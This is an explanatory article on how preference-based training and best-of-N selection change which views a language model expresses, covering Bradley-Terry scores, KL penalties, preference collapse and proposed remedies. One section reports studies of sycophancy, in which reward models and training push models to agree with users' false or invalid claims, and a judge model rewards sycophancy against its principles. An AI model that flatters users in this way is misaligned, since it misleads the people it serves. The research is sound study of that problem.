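# Does selecting AI outputs by human preference favour some perspectives?

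## How are a model's outputs ranked and selected, and what counts as favouring a perspective?

A language model writes an answer by sampling from the probabilities it assigns to every possible continuation of a text, so the same question may get a different answer each time. Developers ask people to judge which of several answers is better, then train the model to produce more answers like the ones people chose. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Some services also have the model draft several answers to a user's question, then use such judgements to score the drafts and show the user only the highest-scoring one.

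When people choose between a model's outputs, much of what they judge has little to do with viewpoint, such as whether an answer is clear or gets a date right. But on topics like immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, choosing between two answers can mean choosing between two perspectives. A perspective (or view) here means a stance on a contested question, or an ordering of values, that a reader can recognise in an output. Whether preference-based selection favours some perspectives over others depends partly on how the selection works and partly on the baseline used for comparison.

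### From several answers to one score

Suppose a model generates four candidate outputs for the prompt "Should the voting age be lowered to sixteen?" Two argue for the change, one argues against it, and one presents both sides without choosing. A person called a rater compares the outputs and ranks them.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe this step in unusual detail for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test and had them rank between four and nine outputs per prompt, which yields between six and 36 pairs. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the researchers had most comparisons labelled by only one contractor each, so for a typical prompt the data contain one person's choice and don't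 show who would have chosen differently.

The raters also had written instructions. Ouyang and colleagues told their raters to reward epistemic humility, and suspect this is why InstructGPT sometimes hedged on questions with a fairly clear answer. On the voting-age prompt, the same instruction would help the output that sets out both sides.

Raters often mark how much better one output is than another, but Lambert (2025) notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that developers most commonly reduce the mark to "chosen" and "rejected". This loses some information about how strongly raters preferred an output. Meta used the size of the preference in training Llama 2, but stopped doing so for Llama 3 after the gains shrank.

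From these pairs developers train a reward model, which gives any output a single number, its reward or score. The link between scores and choices is usually the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs to the same prompt. If the scores are equal, a rater has a 50% chance of picking A. If A scores 0.4 higher, the chance is about 60%, and if it scores 2 higher, about 88%. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every output's score changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the raters' recorded choices as probable as possible under the formula, which pushes the score of each chosen output above that of the rejected one.

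The formula does not account for who made each choice. If 60% of the comparisons favour an answer for votes at sixteen over an answer against, the fitted lead is 0.4, whether every rater wavered or six in ten firmly held one view and four in ten the other. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) is a survey that treats the whole process as a kind of voting. It points out that the standard method treats conflicting choices as noisy observations of one shared truth.

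A reward model's score has to reflect tone, format, length and accuracy as well as stance, as Lambert stresses in *Lecture 8* of a course based on the textbook. An answer in favour of votes at sixteen could therefore score well because it is better organised, and its view would be favoured too. The reward model also has to generalise. InstructGPT's was trained on comparisons for 33,000 prompts, most of them requests to write, brainstorm or answer ordinary questions, and only occasionally about controversial topics. Such a model's score for an argument about the voting age is therefore based largely on comparisons about other subjects.

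### Using the score

The classic use is further training. The language model answers a large set of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm shifts the language model's probabilities towards what scored well. The aim is to maximise

expected reward − β × KL(trained model ‖ base model)

The first term is the average score of the trained model's answers. On its own, it would push the model towards whatever scores highest, however strange. The second term penalises moving away from the base model, which here means the model just before preference training. (Developers have usually already fine-tuned that model on example answers, so it is not the raw text predictor that "base model" often means.) The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model has moved. It is calculated by working out how many times likelier each of the trained model's outputs has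 become than under the base model, then averaging the logarithms of those ratios over the outputs.

The number β is the weight on the KL penalty. A large β keeps the trained model close to the base model, and a small β allows it to move further away to increase reward. Notation varies between papers. Halpern and colleagues put the inverse of β in front of the KL term, so in their notation a larger β means stronger optimisation. Below, β is always the penalty weight.

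*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) gives two reasons for penalising a model's distance from the base model. A reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, so a model that moves too far from the base model may get high scores that are meaningless. The penalty also preserves variety by preventing the model from converging on a single high-scoring answer. On a contested question, the KL penalty is therefore the only part of the objective that protects a lower-scoring view, and it does so only to the extent that the base model already expressed that view.

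Rafailov and colleagues went on to show that the separate reward model is unnecessary. The objective above has an exact solution, in which each output's probability is its base probability multiplied by exp(reward/β) and then rescaled so that everything sums to one. Turned around, the solution expresses the difference between two outputs' rewards through how far the trained model has raised each one's probability above its base value:

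r(A) − r(B) = β × [log(trained(A) / base(A)) − log(trained(B) / base(B))]

Direct preference optimization (DPO) puts this difference into the Bradley-Terry formula and trains the language model directly on raters' choices. It aims at the same objective as reinforcement learning but is simpler to run. The score is still there, implicit in the language model's own probabilities.

Best-of-N selection draws N candidate outputs from a model, scores each and returns the one with the highest score, without changing the model itself. According to Lambert, the "Pro" tiers of chat services, which use extra computing on each query, often rely on related techniques. With N = 1, the user gets an ordinary answer from the base model. A larger N raises the expected score but also moves the outputs further from the base model's. Researchers measure this distance as KL divergence and commonly calculate it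 as log N − (N − 1)/N. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) shows that the true distance can be very different. Suppose a model has only two possible answers, with probabilities of 60% and 40%. Even if selection always returned the rarer one, the KL divergence would be log(1/0.4), about 0.92, while the formula gives 1.84 for N = 16. The formula may therefore overstate how far selection shifts the positions users see on contested questions, where many differently worded candidates may express only two or three positions.

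Developers can also ask a language model which of two answers is better, giving it the question, both answers and instructions for judging them. A reward model, by contrast, scores each answer separately, as *JudgeBench* (2024) notes. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), the study that established the practice of using language models as judges, found that strong models agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with each other. Its prompt instructs the model to consider factors such as helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and detail, and not to favour an answer for being longer or shown first, but does not mention political or moral stance.

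Lambert's rule of thumb is that human choices are noisy but not very biased, while a model's choices are consistent but more biased. When forty contractors disagree, their biases partly cancel out, but a single judge model with a slight bias towards one perspective can favour it in every comparison.

### Tilt and narrowing

Suppose a base model answers the voting-age question many times, and of the answers that take a side, 60% are for the change and 40% against. After preference training, the split might become 40% for and 60% against, or 95% for and 5% against. Both are changes in the mix of views, but they need separate names because the first reverses the majority and the second enlarges it.

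The move to 40/60 is a tilt, meaning a change in which views are common relative to a stated baseline. The former minority view now leads, but a user who asks twice is as likely as before to see both views, because the chance that two random answers disagree is 48% in each case. The move to 95/5 is a tilt towards the view that was already ahead, but it also causes narrowing, meaning a fall in the number or evenness of the views that appear. The chance that two answers disagree drops to 9.5%, and most people who use the second model will never see the minority view.

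The KL divergence does not separate these effects. Going from 60/40 to 85/15 and going from 60/40 to 33/67 both give a divergence of about 0.15, although the first makes the outputs much more uniform and the second hardly does. If a paper reports only a model's divergence from its base, readers cannot tell which of the two happened.

Neutral answers make it harder to say what counts as favouring a perspective. If a model's answers go from 30% for, 40% neutral and 30% against to 10% for, 80% neutral and 10% against, the two sides are still equal, but each has lost two thirds of its share. This is narrowing, and it is also a tilt if declining to take a side counts as a perspective. On some questions it clearly does, because someone who thinks the matter is settled will not see an even-handed answer as neutral.

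### Favoured compared with what?

Whether a model favours a perspective depends on what it is compared with. The obvious baselines are the base model's outputs, the raters' opinions, the public's opinions, and the evidence on the matter, and the same model can be tilted relative to one but not another. Suppose that, after selection, 40% of a model's outputs support votes at sixteen and 60% oppose them, while the raters split 40/60 and the public 50/50 (all figures are invented). The model then matches its raters but leans against votes at sixteen relative to the public.

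| Baseline | Share in favour, by that baseline | Share in favour, in the outputs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model's outputs | 60% | 40% | 20 points against the change |
| Raters' opinions | 40% | 40% | no tilt |
| Public's opinions | 50% | 40% | 10 points against the change |
| Evidence | no share to compare | 40% | does not settle the question |

The last row is empty because evidence alone cannot settle who ought to vote, though it can bear on factual claims in the debate, such as whether sixteen-year-olds would turn out. On a purely factual question, the evidence baseline can conflict directly with the public baseline. Rafailov and colleagues imagine a misconception that half of all people believe. A model that repeats it in half of its answers represents the public perfectly but is wrong half the time. Most people would want selection to tilt those outputs strongly towards the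 correct answer and to narrow them.

For questions of value, surveys are the natural source of answers to compare a model with. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, turns a reward model's scores for the possible answers to a survey question into percentages and compares them with the answers of all respondents and of particular demographic groups. Elle notes that such questions have no "correct" answers. One of the datasets, built from Pew Research Center surveys, covers 493 questions and 60 groups. "The public" in this dataset means the people Pew surveys, who live in the United States, so a model that matched them exactly could still be far from opinion in India or Poland.

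Raters' opinions are hard to infer from their choices, because someone who opposes votes at sixteen may still prefer a well-argued case in favour to a sloppy case against. Lambert lists it as an open question whether raters follow their instructions or their own values. Raters are also not a representative sample of the public. Ouyang and colleagues describe theirs as mostly English-speaking people living in the United States or Southeast Asia, and add that the researchers who wrote the instructions and the customers who supplied the prompts also shaped the result. In one test, they trained reward models on choices from four-fifths of the contractors and predicted the choices of the rest with 69.6% accuracy, against 72.4% for contractors whose choices were in the training data. This is good evidence that the scores capture more than individual quirks, but weak evidence about the preferences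 of people who would never have been hired.

The base model is the right baseline for measuring the effect of selection, because everything else is held fixed. It can't be assumed to be neutral, since it picked up its own mix of views from internet text and from the example answers used in fine-tuning, so a tilt away from it is not necessarily a fault. If preference training had instead moved the voting-age answers from 60/40 to 50/50, selection would have shifted them ten points against the change and brought them exactly into line with the public.

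## How does picking the highest-scoring output change the mix of views?

Suppose a reward model's scores are fixed. Answers in favour of votes at sixteen get a mix of high and low scores, and so do answers against. Training and best-of-N selection use only these scores, without separate information about which side an answer takes. They still change how often each side appears, and fairly simple formulas give the size of the change.

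### The best possible trained model

Written out for a prompt x, the exact solution to the penalised training objective is

π(y|x) = π_base(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Here π_base(y|x) is the base model's probability of output y, r(x,y) is that output's score, and the rescaling factor Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's outputs.

To see why no other model does better, take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(x,y) = β × [log π(y|x) − log π_base(y|x) + log Z(x)]. If this expression replaces the reward in the objective for any model q, the base-model terms cancel, leaving

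expected reward − β × KL(q ‖ π_base) = β × log Z(x) − β × KL(q ‖ π)

The term β × log Z(x) is the same for every q. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models are identical, so the best q is π. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) gives a similar proof. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, notes that physicists know the formula for π as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution and that researchers fine-tuning language models largely rediscovered it.

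If one output scores one point higher than another, the formula multiplies its probability relative to the other's by exp(1/β), which is about 2.7 when β is 1 and about 22,000 when β is 0.1.

### When a view becomes more common

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use this optimum to work out what happens to any trait of an output. Let g be 1 if an output has the trait (arguing for votes at sixteen, say) and 0 if it does not. Then

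share after training − share before = Cov(g, exp(r/β)) / Z

The covariance is taken over the base model's outputs. It is positive if outputs with the trait have a higher exponentiated reward, on average, than outputs without it. The trait becomes more common exactly when this is so. (The β in Shapira and colleagues' own formulas is the inverse of this one.)

When there are two views, A and B, training multiplies the odds of A against B by the average of exp(r/β) over the base model's answers for A, divided by the same average for B. If this ratio is 7.4, training raises A from 50% of the outputs to 88%, but from 1% only to 7%. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify if the base model almost always gives the same answer.

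When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to a straight line, so the view with the higher average score gains share. As β shrinks, the few highest-scoring answers come to dominate the average of the exponentials, and the direction can reverse. Shapira and colleagues construct a case of this, which can be illustrated with simple numbers. Suppose two views start with equal shares. Every answer for view A scores 1, while answers for view B score 0 nine times in ten and 3 one time in ten, for an average of 0.3. With β = 2, view A's share rises to 55%, but with β = 1 it falls to 48%, and with β = 0.5 to 15%. A developer who saw view A gain under weak optimisation would be wrong to expect the same under strong optimisation.

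These formulas describe training that has reached its ideal end point. Real algorithms only approximate that point, and they use reward models trained on limited data, so the formulas predict the direction of a change better than its exact size.

### The same calculation for best-of-N

For best-of-N selection the formula is exact, provided that no two candidates tie. Let U be an output's reward quantile, the share of the base model's outputs that score no higher than it does. An output wins only if all N − 1 other candidates score below it, which happens with probability U^(N−1). Shapira and colleagues show that

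share after selection − share before = N × Cov(g, U^(N−1))

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a formula for how picking the highest-scoring of N outputs changes each output's probability. An output at quantile u of the base model's scores becomes N·u^(N−1) times as likely, so u^(N−1) plays the role that the exponentiated reward plays in training. With N = 16, an output at the top of the base model's range becomes 16 times as likely, one at the 90th percentile about 3.3 times as likely, and a median output about 2,000 times less likely.

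Suppose a base model expresses two views equally often, and the highest-scoring of N candidate answers is selected. Scores for view A are spread evenly between 0.2 and 1.2, and scores for view B evenly between 0 and 1. The ranges mostly overlap, but only answers for view A can score above 1. A fifth of view A's answers do, which is a tenth of all candidates. The selected answer always expresses view A if any candidate scores above 1, and otherwise the two views are almost equally likely to be selected. View B's share of selected answers is therefore (0.9^N + 0.1^N)/2.

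| Candidates drawn (N) | Chance that at least one scores above 1 | View A's share | View B's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 34% | 67% | 33% |
| 16 | 81% | 91% | 9% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Researchers use pools of this size. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, selects from 16, 64 and 256 candidates. With 256 candidates, the highest-scoring output would express view B for about one in a trillion prompts.

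The gap behind these figures is small. If the scores follow the Bradley-Terry model, a rater comparing a random answer for each view prefers the one for view A about 55% of the time. Best-of-16 selects view A 91% of the time. Penalised training on the same scores gives view A 55% of the outputs at β = 1, 88% at β = 0.1 and 98% at β = 0.05. Both views start with equal shares of the outputs here, so these results don't depend on the extra advantage that a majority view can have.

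### Equal scores, missing views and deliberate changes

If scores have the same distribution for both views, selection does not change the views' shares, however strong it is. Equal averages alone do not guarantee this. Suppose scores for view A are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and scores for view B from 0.25 to 0.75, so that both average 0.5. Best-of-16 still returns view A 92% of the time, because every candidate scoring above 0.75 argues for A. A view can therefore gain share because the quality of the base model's arguments for it varies more. Comparing only the two views' average scores would not reveal this effect.

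Selection cannot produce a view that the base model never expresses, since both formulas multiply the view's starting probability, and zero times anything is zero. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a typical language model gives every possible text some probability, so the practical limit is whether a rare text is likely to be drawn. A view that appears in one answer in a thousand has a 1.6% chance of being among 16 candidates and a 23% chance of being among 256, and it cannot be selected if it isn't among them, however high it would score. Wahi adds that training can make a very rare behaviour common, which best-of-N can do only by drawing enough candidates to find it each time.

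Direct experimental evidence shows that changing the score alone changes the views in a model's answers. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) scored candidate answers on many separate criteria, including how far each answer developed liberal and conservative arguments. They then fine-tuned the model on the highest-scoring candidate for each prompt. They varied only the weights in the score, keeping the prompts, candidates and training procedure the same. The political questions covered 25 American topics, and a separate language model judged whether liberals or conservatives would receive each answer more favourably.

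As Gaebler and colleagues shifted the score's weight from liberal towards conservative argument, all three models they trained moved the same way, even on topics left out of the training. The shifts were about as large as the differences among existing models, and two of the three models reached or passed both ends of the existing models' range. The experiment shows that selecting from a fixed set of candidates is enough to pass on a political preference contained in the score. It does not show that ordinary reward models lean left or right, because the researchers added the preference on purpose.

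### The order of scores and their size

Best-of-N uses only the order of the scores, so the same candidate wins if a developer doubles them all, squares them (when they are positive) or transforms them in any other way that keeps the order. *InfAlign* (2024) proves that reward quantiles stay the same under every such transformation. Penalised training also depends on how far apart the scores are. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten. In the example with evenly spread scores, that would raise view A's share after training at β = 1 from 55% to 88%, while its share under best-of-16 would stay at 91%.

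The same reward model can make best-of-N favour one view and training favour the other. In the earlier example, view A always scores 1 and view B usually scores 0, with a rare top score of 3. If that top score drops to 1.1, the order of the scores stays the same, so best-of-64 still returns view A in only 4% of cases. But training with β = 0.5 now gives view A 80% of the outputs, up from 15%. Someone who tested this reward model with best-of-N would wrongly expect the trained model to favour view B.

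The size of a score is also the part that human choices determine least precisely. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) considers two very good answers, one preferred to a reference answer 99% of the time and the other 99.9% of the time. Few readers would notice the difference. Yet under the Bradley-Terry model, the scores are far enough apart that training with a penalty weight of 1 multiplies the relative probability of the better answer by about 10. Wang and colleagues propose a transformation that flattens scores above the reference answer, which reduces the factor to 1.01. If the two answers expressed different views, the decision to use this transformation would largely determine whether the lower-scoring view survived training. Best-of-N would pick the 99.9% answer over the other with or without the transformation.

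The spread of scores affects the speed of training too. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the outputs a language model is likely to produce, training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter language model, using an established reward model as a stand-in for true human preferences. They trained the language model on a version of that reward model with its scores moved closer together but their order unchanged, so its ranking was still perfect. The true reward rose more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models, which ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own outputs correctly but gave those outputs more widely spread scores. The researchers had first put all the scores on a common scale,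 so differences in units alone don't explain the result.

Razin and colleagues prove that a reward model with a perfect ranking is always optimal for best-of-N. In training, however, developers commonly stop after a few passes through the data, so the mix of views also depends on how fast the model learns. Two reward models that rank the views identically could therefore produce quite different mixes through training, although best-of-N would give the same result with either.

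The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning models with a method called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). For each prompt, GRPO draws a group of candidates, subtracts the group's average score from each score and divides by the group's spread. *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?* (2025) shows that this rescaling leads to a different result from the exponential formula. With groups of two, the better candidate gets the same rescaled score however narrowly it won, so only the order counts. A small but consistent lead for one view could then have as much effect as a large one.

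### When the favoured view is the questioner's own

So far view A has been the same for everyone. But a reward model scores an answer together with its prompt, and prompts often reveal what the user thinks, so the favoured view may be whatever the user already believes. Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira and colleagues treat it as an ordinary case of selection in which the trait g is agreement with a false belief stated or implied in the prompt.

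They tested how often reward models favour such agreement, using factual questions from existing benchmarks. In some prompts, the user suggested a wrong answer, with a hint such as "I think the answer is X". In others, the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. They generated 128 answers to each prompt, telling the model to support the user's position in half and to put accuracy first in the other half. They then scored the answers with public reward models of three designs, with about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The rate was similar for all three reward models and slightly higher when the user challenged the first answer.

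So the correction scored higher on most prompts, and selection should reduce sycophancy on those prompts and increase it on the rest. To check this, Shapira and colleagues sampled ordinary answers from a different model, without telling it to agree or to correct, and applied best-of-N. As N grew, the selected answers became less sycophantic where correction had scored higher and more sycophantic where agreement had. This is good support for the theory because the researchers sorted the prompts using one set of answers and tested the prediction on another.

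They also found that a publicly available model trained with reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than the version it started from. This fits the theory but is weaker evidence, because they did not vary the reward in that training themselves. They acknowledge that answers written to support the user may also sound warmer or more confident, and that the reward models may have been responding partly to that.

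These questions had right and wrong answers, but the same mechanism could apply to contested ones. Shapira and colleagues note that raters can favour agreement on prompts from both sides of an issue, so a dataset that covers both sides equally does not remove the problem. Suppose agreeing answers have the scores of view A in the table above, disagreeing answers have those of view B, and a service uses best-of-16. Supporters and opponents of votes at sixteen would then each get an answer that agreed with them 91% of the time. If the two groups were the same size, the service's answers would split 50/50 overall, so pooling them would hide the fact that most users were getting answers that matched their own opinion.

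In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly raters favour agreement in three datasets of human choices. They took the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the more agreeable answer and subtracted the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, a dataset from Anthropic; 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where users vote on answers to their own questions; and only 1.5 in Community Alignment, which draws raters from five countries.

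Much of this preference was harmless because the user was right. But when users made moral or interpersonal claims that the researchers' automated grader judged invalid, the figure was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena and −2.3 in Community Alignment. Who rates the answers, and under what instructions, evidently matters a lot. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, but these datasets differ in too many ways to test that.

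A ten-point margin can have a large effect. The example with evenly spread scores starts from about the same margin and ends with view A in 91% of answers at N = 16. The comparison is rough because the datasets mix many prompts, and the direction of the preference may vary between them.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that a small preference grew during training. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with GRPO, using a language model to judge its answers by rubrics for 20 values. They chose values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, one rubric rewarded it and another rewarded its opposite. After 10 steps, inappropriate agreement was 0.34 percentage points more common under the rubrics that rewarded the values. As the theory predicts, the gap grew with training, to 1.07 points after 250 steps, 1.66 after 500 and 2.95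 after 1,000. The final gap was still small, at 39.9% of answers compared with 36.9%. Twenty values picked at random produced gaps in both directions.

Not every judge rewards sycophancy. Gaebler and colleagues had three language models rank answers according to principles that Anthropic publishes for its Claude models, then used the rankings to estimate what each model rewarded. Sycophancy raised an answer's score with one model, made almost no difference with another and lowered the score with the third. The principles explicitly discourage sycophancy, so the model that rewarded it went against its instructions.

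Answers can also shift towards a user's opinions when the service doesn't choose between drafts at the time of answering. Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the question and compared the answers of 14 models with and without it. When the profile matched the person asking, inappropriate agreement rose by 7 points on average, with increases ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. If two users of the same service get opposite answers, the difference may therefore come from the information the model received about them as well as from how the service scores its drafts.

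## Why can a majority view gain more than its share?

Suppose 70% of raters prefer an answer supporting a voting age of sixteen to one opposing it, and the reward model records that split exactly. With the settings developers commonly use, the best possible model under the training objective would argue for the change almost every time, rather than about 70% of the time. This is because the objective rewards the model for a high average score from the reward model rather than for matching the raters' split.

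### From a split among raters to a near-monopoly

Without the KL penalty, the model with the highest average reward always gives the answer most raters prefer, however small the majority. If 51% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the Bradley-Terry formula gives A a reward 0.04 points higher. A model that gives each answer half the time averages 0.02 points more than one that always gives B, and a model that always gives A averages 0.04 points more. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) start from this 51/49 case in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* and call the result almost trivial, since a weighted average is highest when all the weight is on the highest value. A 99/1 split would lead to the same outputs, so a user could not tell from them how divided the raters were.

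The penalty softens this. Training then multiplies A's odds by the exponential of its lead divided by β, and under the Bradley-Terry model the exponential of the lead is simply the raters' own odds. So if a share p of raters prefers A,

odds of A after training = odds of A in the base model × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

If 70% of raters prefer answer A and 30% prefer the other answer, the odds in favour of A are 7 to 3, or 2.33. Suppose the base model gives both answers equally often. With β = 1, the trained model gives A 70% of the time, matching the raters' split. With β = 0.5, the formula squares the odds, and A's share rises to 84%. With β = 0.1, it raises the odds to the tenth power, about 4,800 to 1. The table shows A's share of the outputs for three base models.

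| Penalty weight (β) | Base model gives A 10% | Base model gives A 50% | Base model gives A 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 70% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 38% | 84% | 98% |
| 0.1 | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.998% |

The bottom row is the realistic one, because developers typically set β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025). Their paper, *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, derives the same result for RLHF and DPO. At β = 0.1, an 80/20 split leaves the minority answer with about one output in a million. Even a 51/49 split becomes 60/40 at β = 0.1 and 98/2 at β = 0.01.

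These figures assume that training reaches its optimum and that the scores are on the Bradley-Terry scale. Xiao and colleagues note that reward models often fit their training comparisons too closely, in which case β may partly correct the scale of the scores. Stopping training early also helps, but they argue it can't remove the problem, because the model is still moving towards a lopsided target.

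### The base model's own lean

A view can also gain more than its share because the base model already favours it, as the right-hand column of the table shows. With β = 1, a base model that gave both answers equally often would reproduce the raters' split, but A gets 95% here because the base model already gave it 90%. In the left-hand column, the base model favours the other answer, and the answer that 70% of raters prefer ends up with 21%. The view that gains too much can therefore be the base model's majority view, even when most raters prefer the other.

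Xiao and colleagues argue that the base model's bias carries over to the trained model through the KL penalty, even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. Replacing the KL divergence with other measures from the same family does not remove this bias, because the base model's probabilities still multiply the result. They coined the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which a minority preference has almost no effect on the trained model's outputs.

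To see whether base models lean that strongly, Xiao and colleagues drew two answers to each prompt and compared the probabilities the base model gave them. The split was very often close to 100% against 0%, while the reward model's preferences between the same answers were much more even. The researchers suspect that answer length is responsible. A language model multiplies together a probability for each successive word, so a long answer is usually far less probable than a short one, and two answers with the same stance could differ a thousandfold in probability. The splits are therefore weaker evidence about views than they look. A view's share depends on the combined probability of all the answers that express it, which the study did not measure.

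### Preference matching

Xiao and colleagues then looked for a training objective whose optimum does reproduce the raters' split, a goal they call preference matching. Under preference matching, each answer's probability is proportional to the exponential of its score, so a 70/30 split among raters produces a 70/30 split in the outputs.

Suppose the objective adds to each output's score r some bonus R(π) that depends only on the output's probability π. At the optimum, shifting a little probability from one output to another cannot help, so r + R(π) + πR′(π) must be the same for every output. Matching also requires r to equal log π plus a constant. Putting the two together gives R(π) + πR′(π) = −log π + constant. The solution is R(π) = −log π, apart from terms that don't affect the optimum. Averaged over the outputs, −log π is the Shannon entropy, a standard measure of spread that is zero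 when a model always gives the same answer. The objective is therefore

expected reward + entropy

The objective no longer includes the base model, and the weight on entropy has to be exactly 1. In the 70/30 example, going from giving A 70% of the time to giving it every time would raise the average score by 0.25 points but lower entropy by 0.61, so the model does better to stay at 70%.

This objective failed when applied directly to language. Almost every possible string of words is gibberish, but the entropy term rewards spreading probability over all of these strings, and the reward model was never trained to score them. The small model OPT-1.3B reached a perplexity (a measure of how improbable its text is, word by word) of 2,344, compared with about 7 under standard training. Xiao and colleagues therefore apply the entropy term only to answers that the base model considers probable enough,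 and keep the ordinary KL penalty for the rest. This makes the result depend on the base model again, and a view that it rarely expresses could fall below the threshold.

The revised method was tested on the HH-RLHF comparisons. The test measured how far the trained model's relative probabilities for a pair of answers to each test prompt diverged from those implied by the scores. The average mismatch fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B.

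The remaining mismatch is large. Where the scores imply a 70/30 split, a model that always gave the minority answer would have a mismatch of only 1.20. The OPT figures are also hard to interpret, because they come from a run with β = 0.1 in which the researchers divided the scores by β before calculating the target, which turns a 70/30 target into 99.98/0.02. With β = 1, where the target is the split implied by the reward model's scores, OPT's mismatch fell from 1.17 to 0.89. The new method also did not make the outputs more varied. Entropy was lower in both headline runs (0.79 against 1.05 for Llama), and the answers were more than twice as long.

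Matching also applies to individual answers rather than to views. Suppose each answer for view A beats each answer for view B 70/30, but A has twice as many well-phrased answers. Perfect matching would then give view A 82% of the outputs.

### Separate weights for spread and closeness

Slocum and colleagues keep the base model in the objective but reduce its influence. They start from the fact that the KL penalty combines two terms:

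−KL(trained model ‖ base model) = entropy + average of log base(y)

The average is over the trained model's outputs y. The entropy term rewards spread. The other term rewards text that the base model finds probable, and by itself it would push every output towards the base model's single likeliest answer. Standard training gives both terms the weight β. Soft Preference Learning (SPL), the method Slocum and colleagues propose, gives entropy its own weight, α, which changes the optimum to

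odds of A after training = (base model's odds)^(β/α) × (raters' odds)^(1/α)

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, if raters favour A by 70 to 30, A makes up 74% of the outputs when its share in the base model was 90%, and 65% when it was 10%. Both results are close to the raters' 70%. In standard training, no single value of β brings both this close. At β = 1, A's share is 95% and 21% respectively, and at β = 0.1 it is more than 99% in both cases.

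In practice, Slocum and colleagues found that quality fell as α rose, and they got the best results between standard training and α = 1.

They also tested whether SPL widens the range of political views. Their models wrote 32 open-ended responses to each of the 60 statements in the Political Compass test, such as "I'd always support my country, whether it was right or wrong". GPT-4o-mini rated each response from 1 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree). With α set to twice β, the ratings for the same statement varied more than under standard DPO.

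Sampling from the DPO model at a higher temperature, which evens out the probabilities of possible next words, increased variation about as much as SPL did. But it also filled the responses with stray code and fragments of other languages. SPL evens out the probabilities of whole answers instead, so an answer that turns into nonsense remains improbable.

The wider range is still far from proportional. Slocum and colleagues used β = 0.1 in their experiments, so α was 0.2, and the formula still raises the raters' odds to the fifth power. If the base model favoured neither view, a 70/30 split among raters would become 98.6/1.4. The test also measured only how much the responses varied and didn't compare them with a survey, so it can't show whether the new mix was closer to people's actual opinions.

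### Is the penalty to blame?

Removing the KL penalty makes the concentration worse in the 51/49 case, although both groups attribute the loss of minority views to that penalty. Experiments also link a weaker penalty to less varied outputs. *SuperHF* (2023), which tests a supervised alternative to reinforcement learning, found that a model trained with no penalty earned the highest rewards but gave very similar outputs. With a penalty weight of 0.35, rewards were slightly lower and the outputs were almost as varied as the base model's. In *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), raising the penalty weight β from 0.05 to 0.075 made outputs more varied but lowered alignment scores somewhat. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) reports that diversity keeps declining throughout training without a penalty.

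Expected reward favours concentrating on one answer, and the penalty is too weak to prevent it. In the 70/30 example, giving A every time gains 0.25 points of score and loses 0.61 of entropy. At a weight of 0.1, that loss subtracts only 0.06, so near-total concentration scores highest. Xiao and Slocum and their colleagues establish that the penalty ties the spread of answers to closeness to the base model, so a developer can't use it to increase one without increasing the other.

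GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, studied the model that training would produce with unlimited computing power and perfect optimisation. They conclude that with common settings this model often concentrates on very few answers. If two answers were equally likely before training and one scores 0.1 points higher, a KL penalty weight of β = 0.001 makes the higher-scoring answer about 10^43 times as likely as the other. An entropy bonus without a base model has the same problem when its weight is small, and measuring the KL divergence in the opposite direction does not reliably fix it. These results are good evidence that the weight matters more than the type of penalty.

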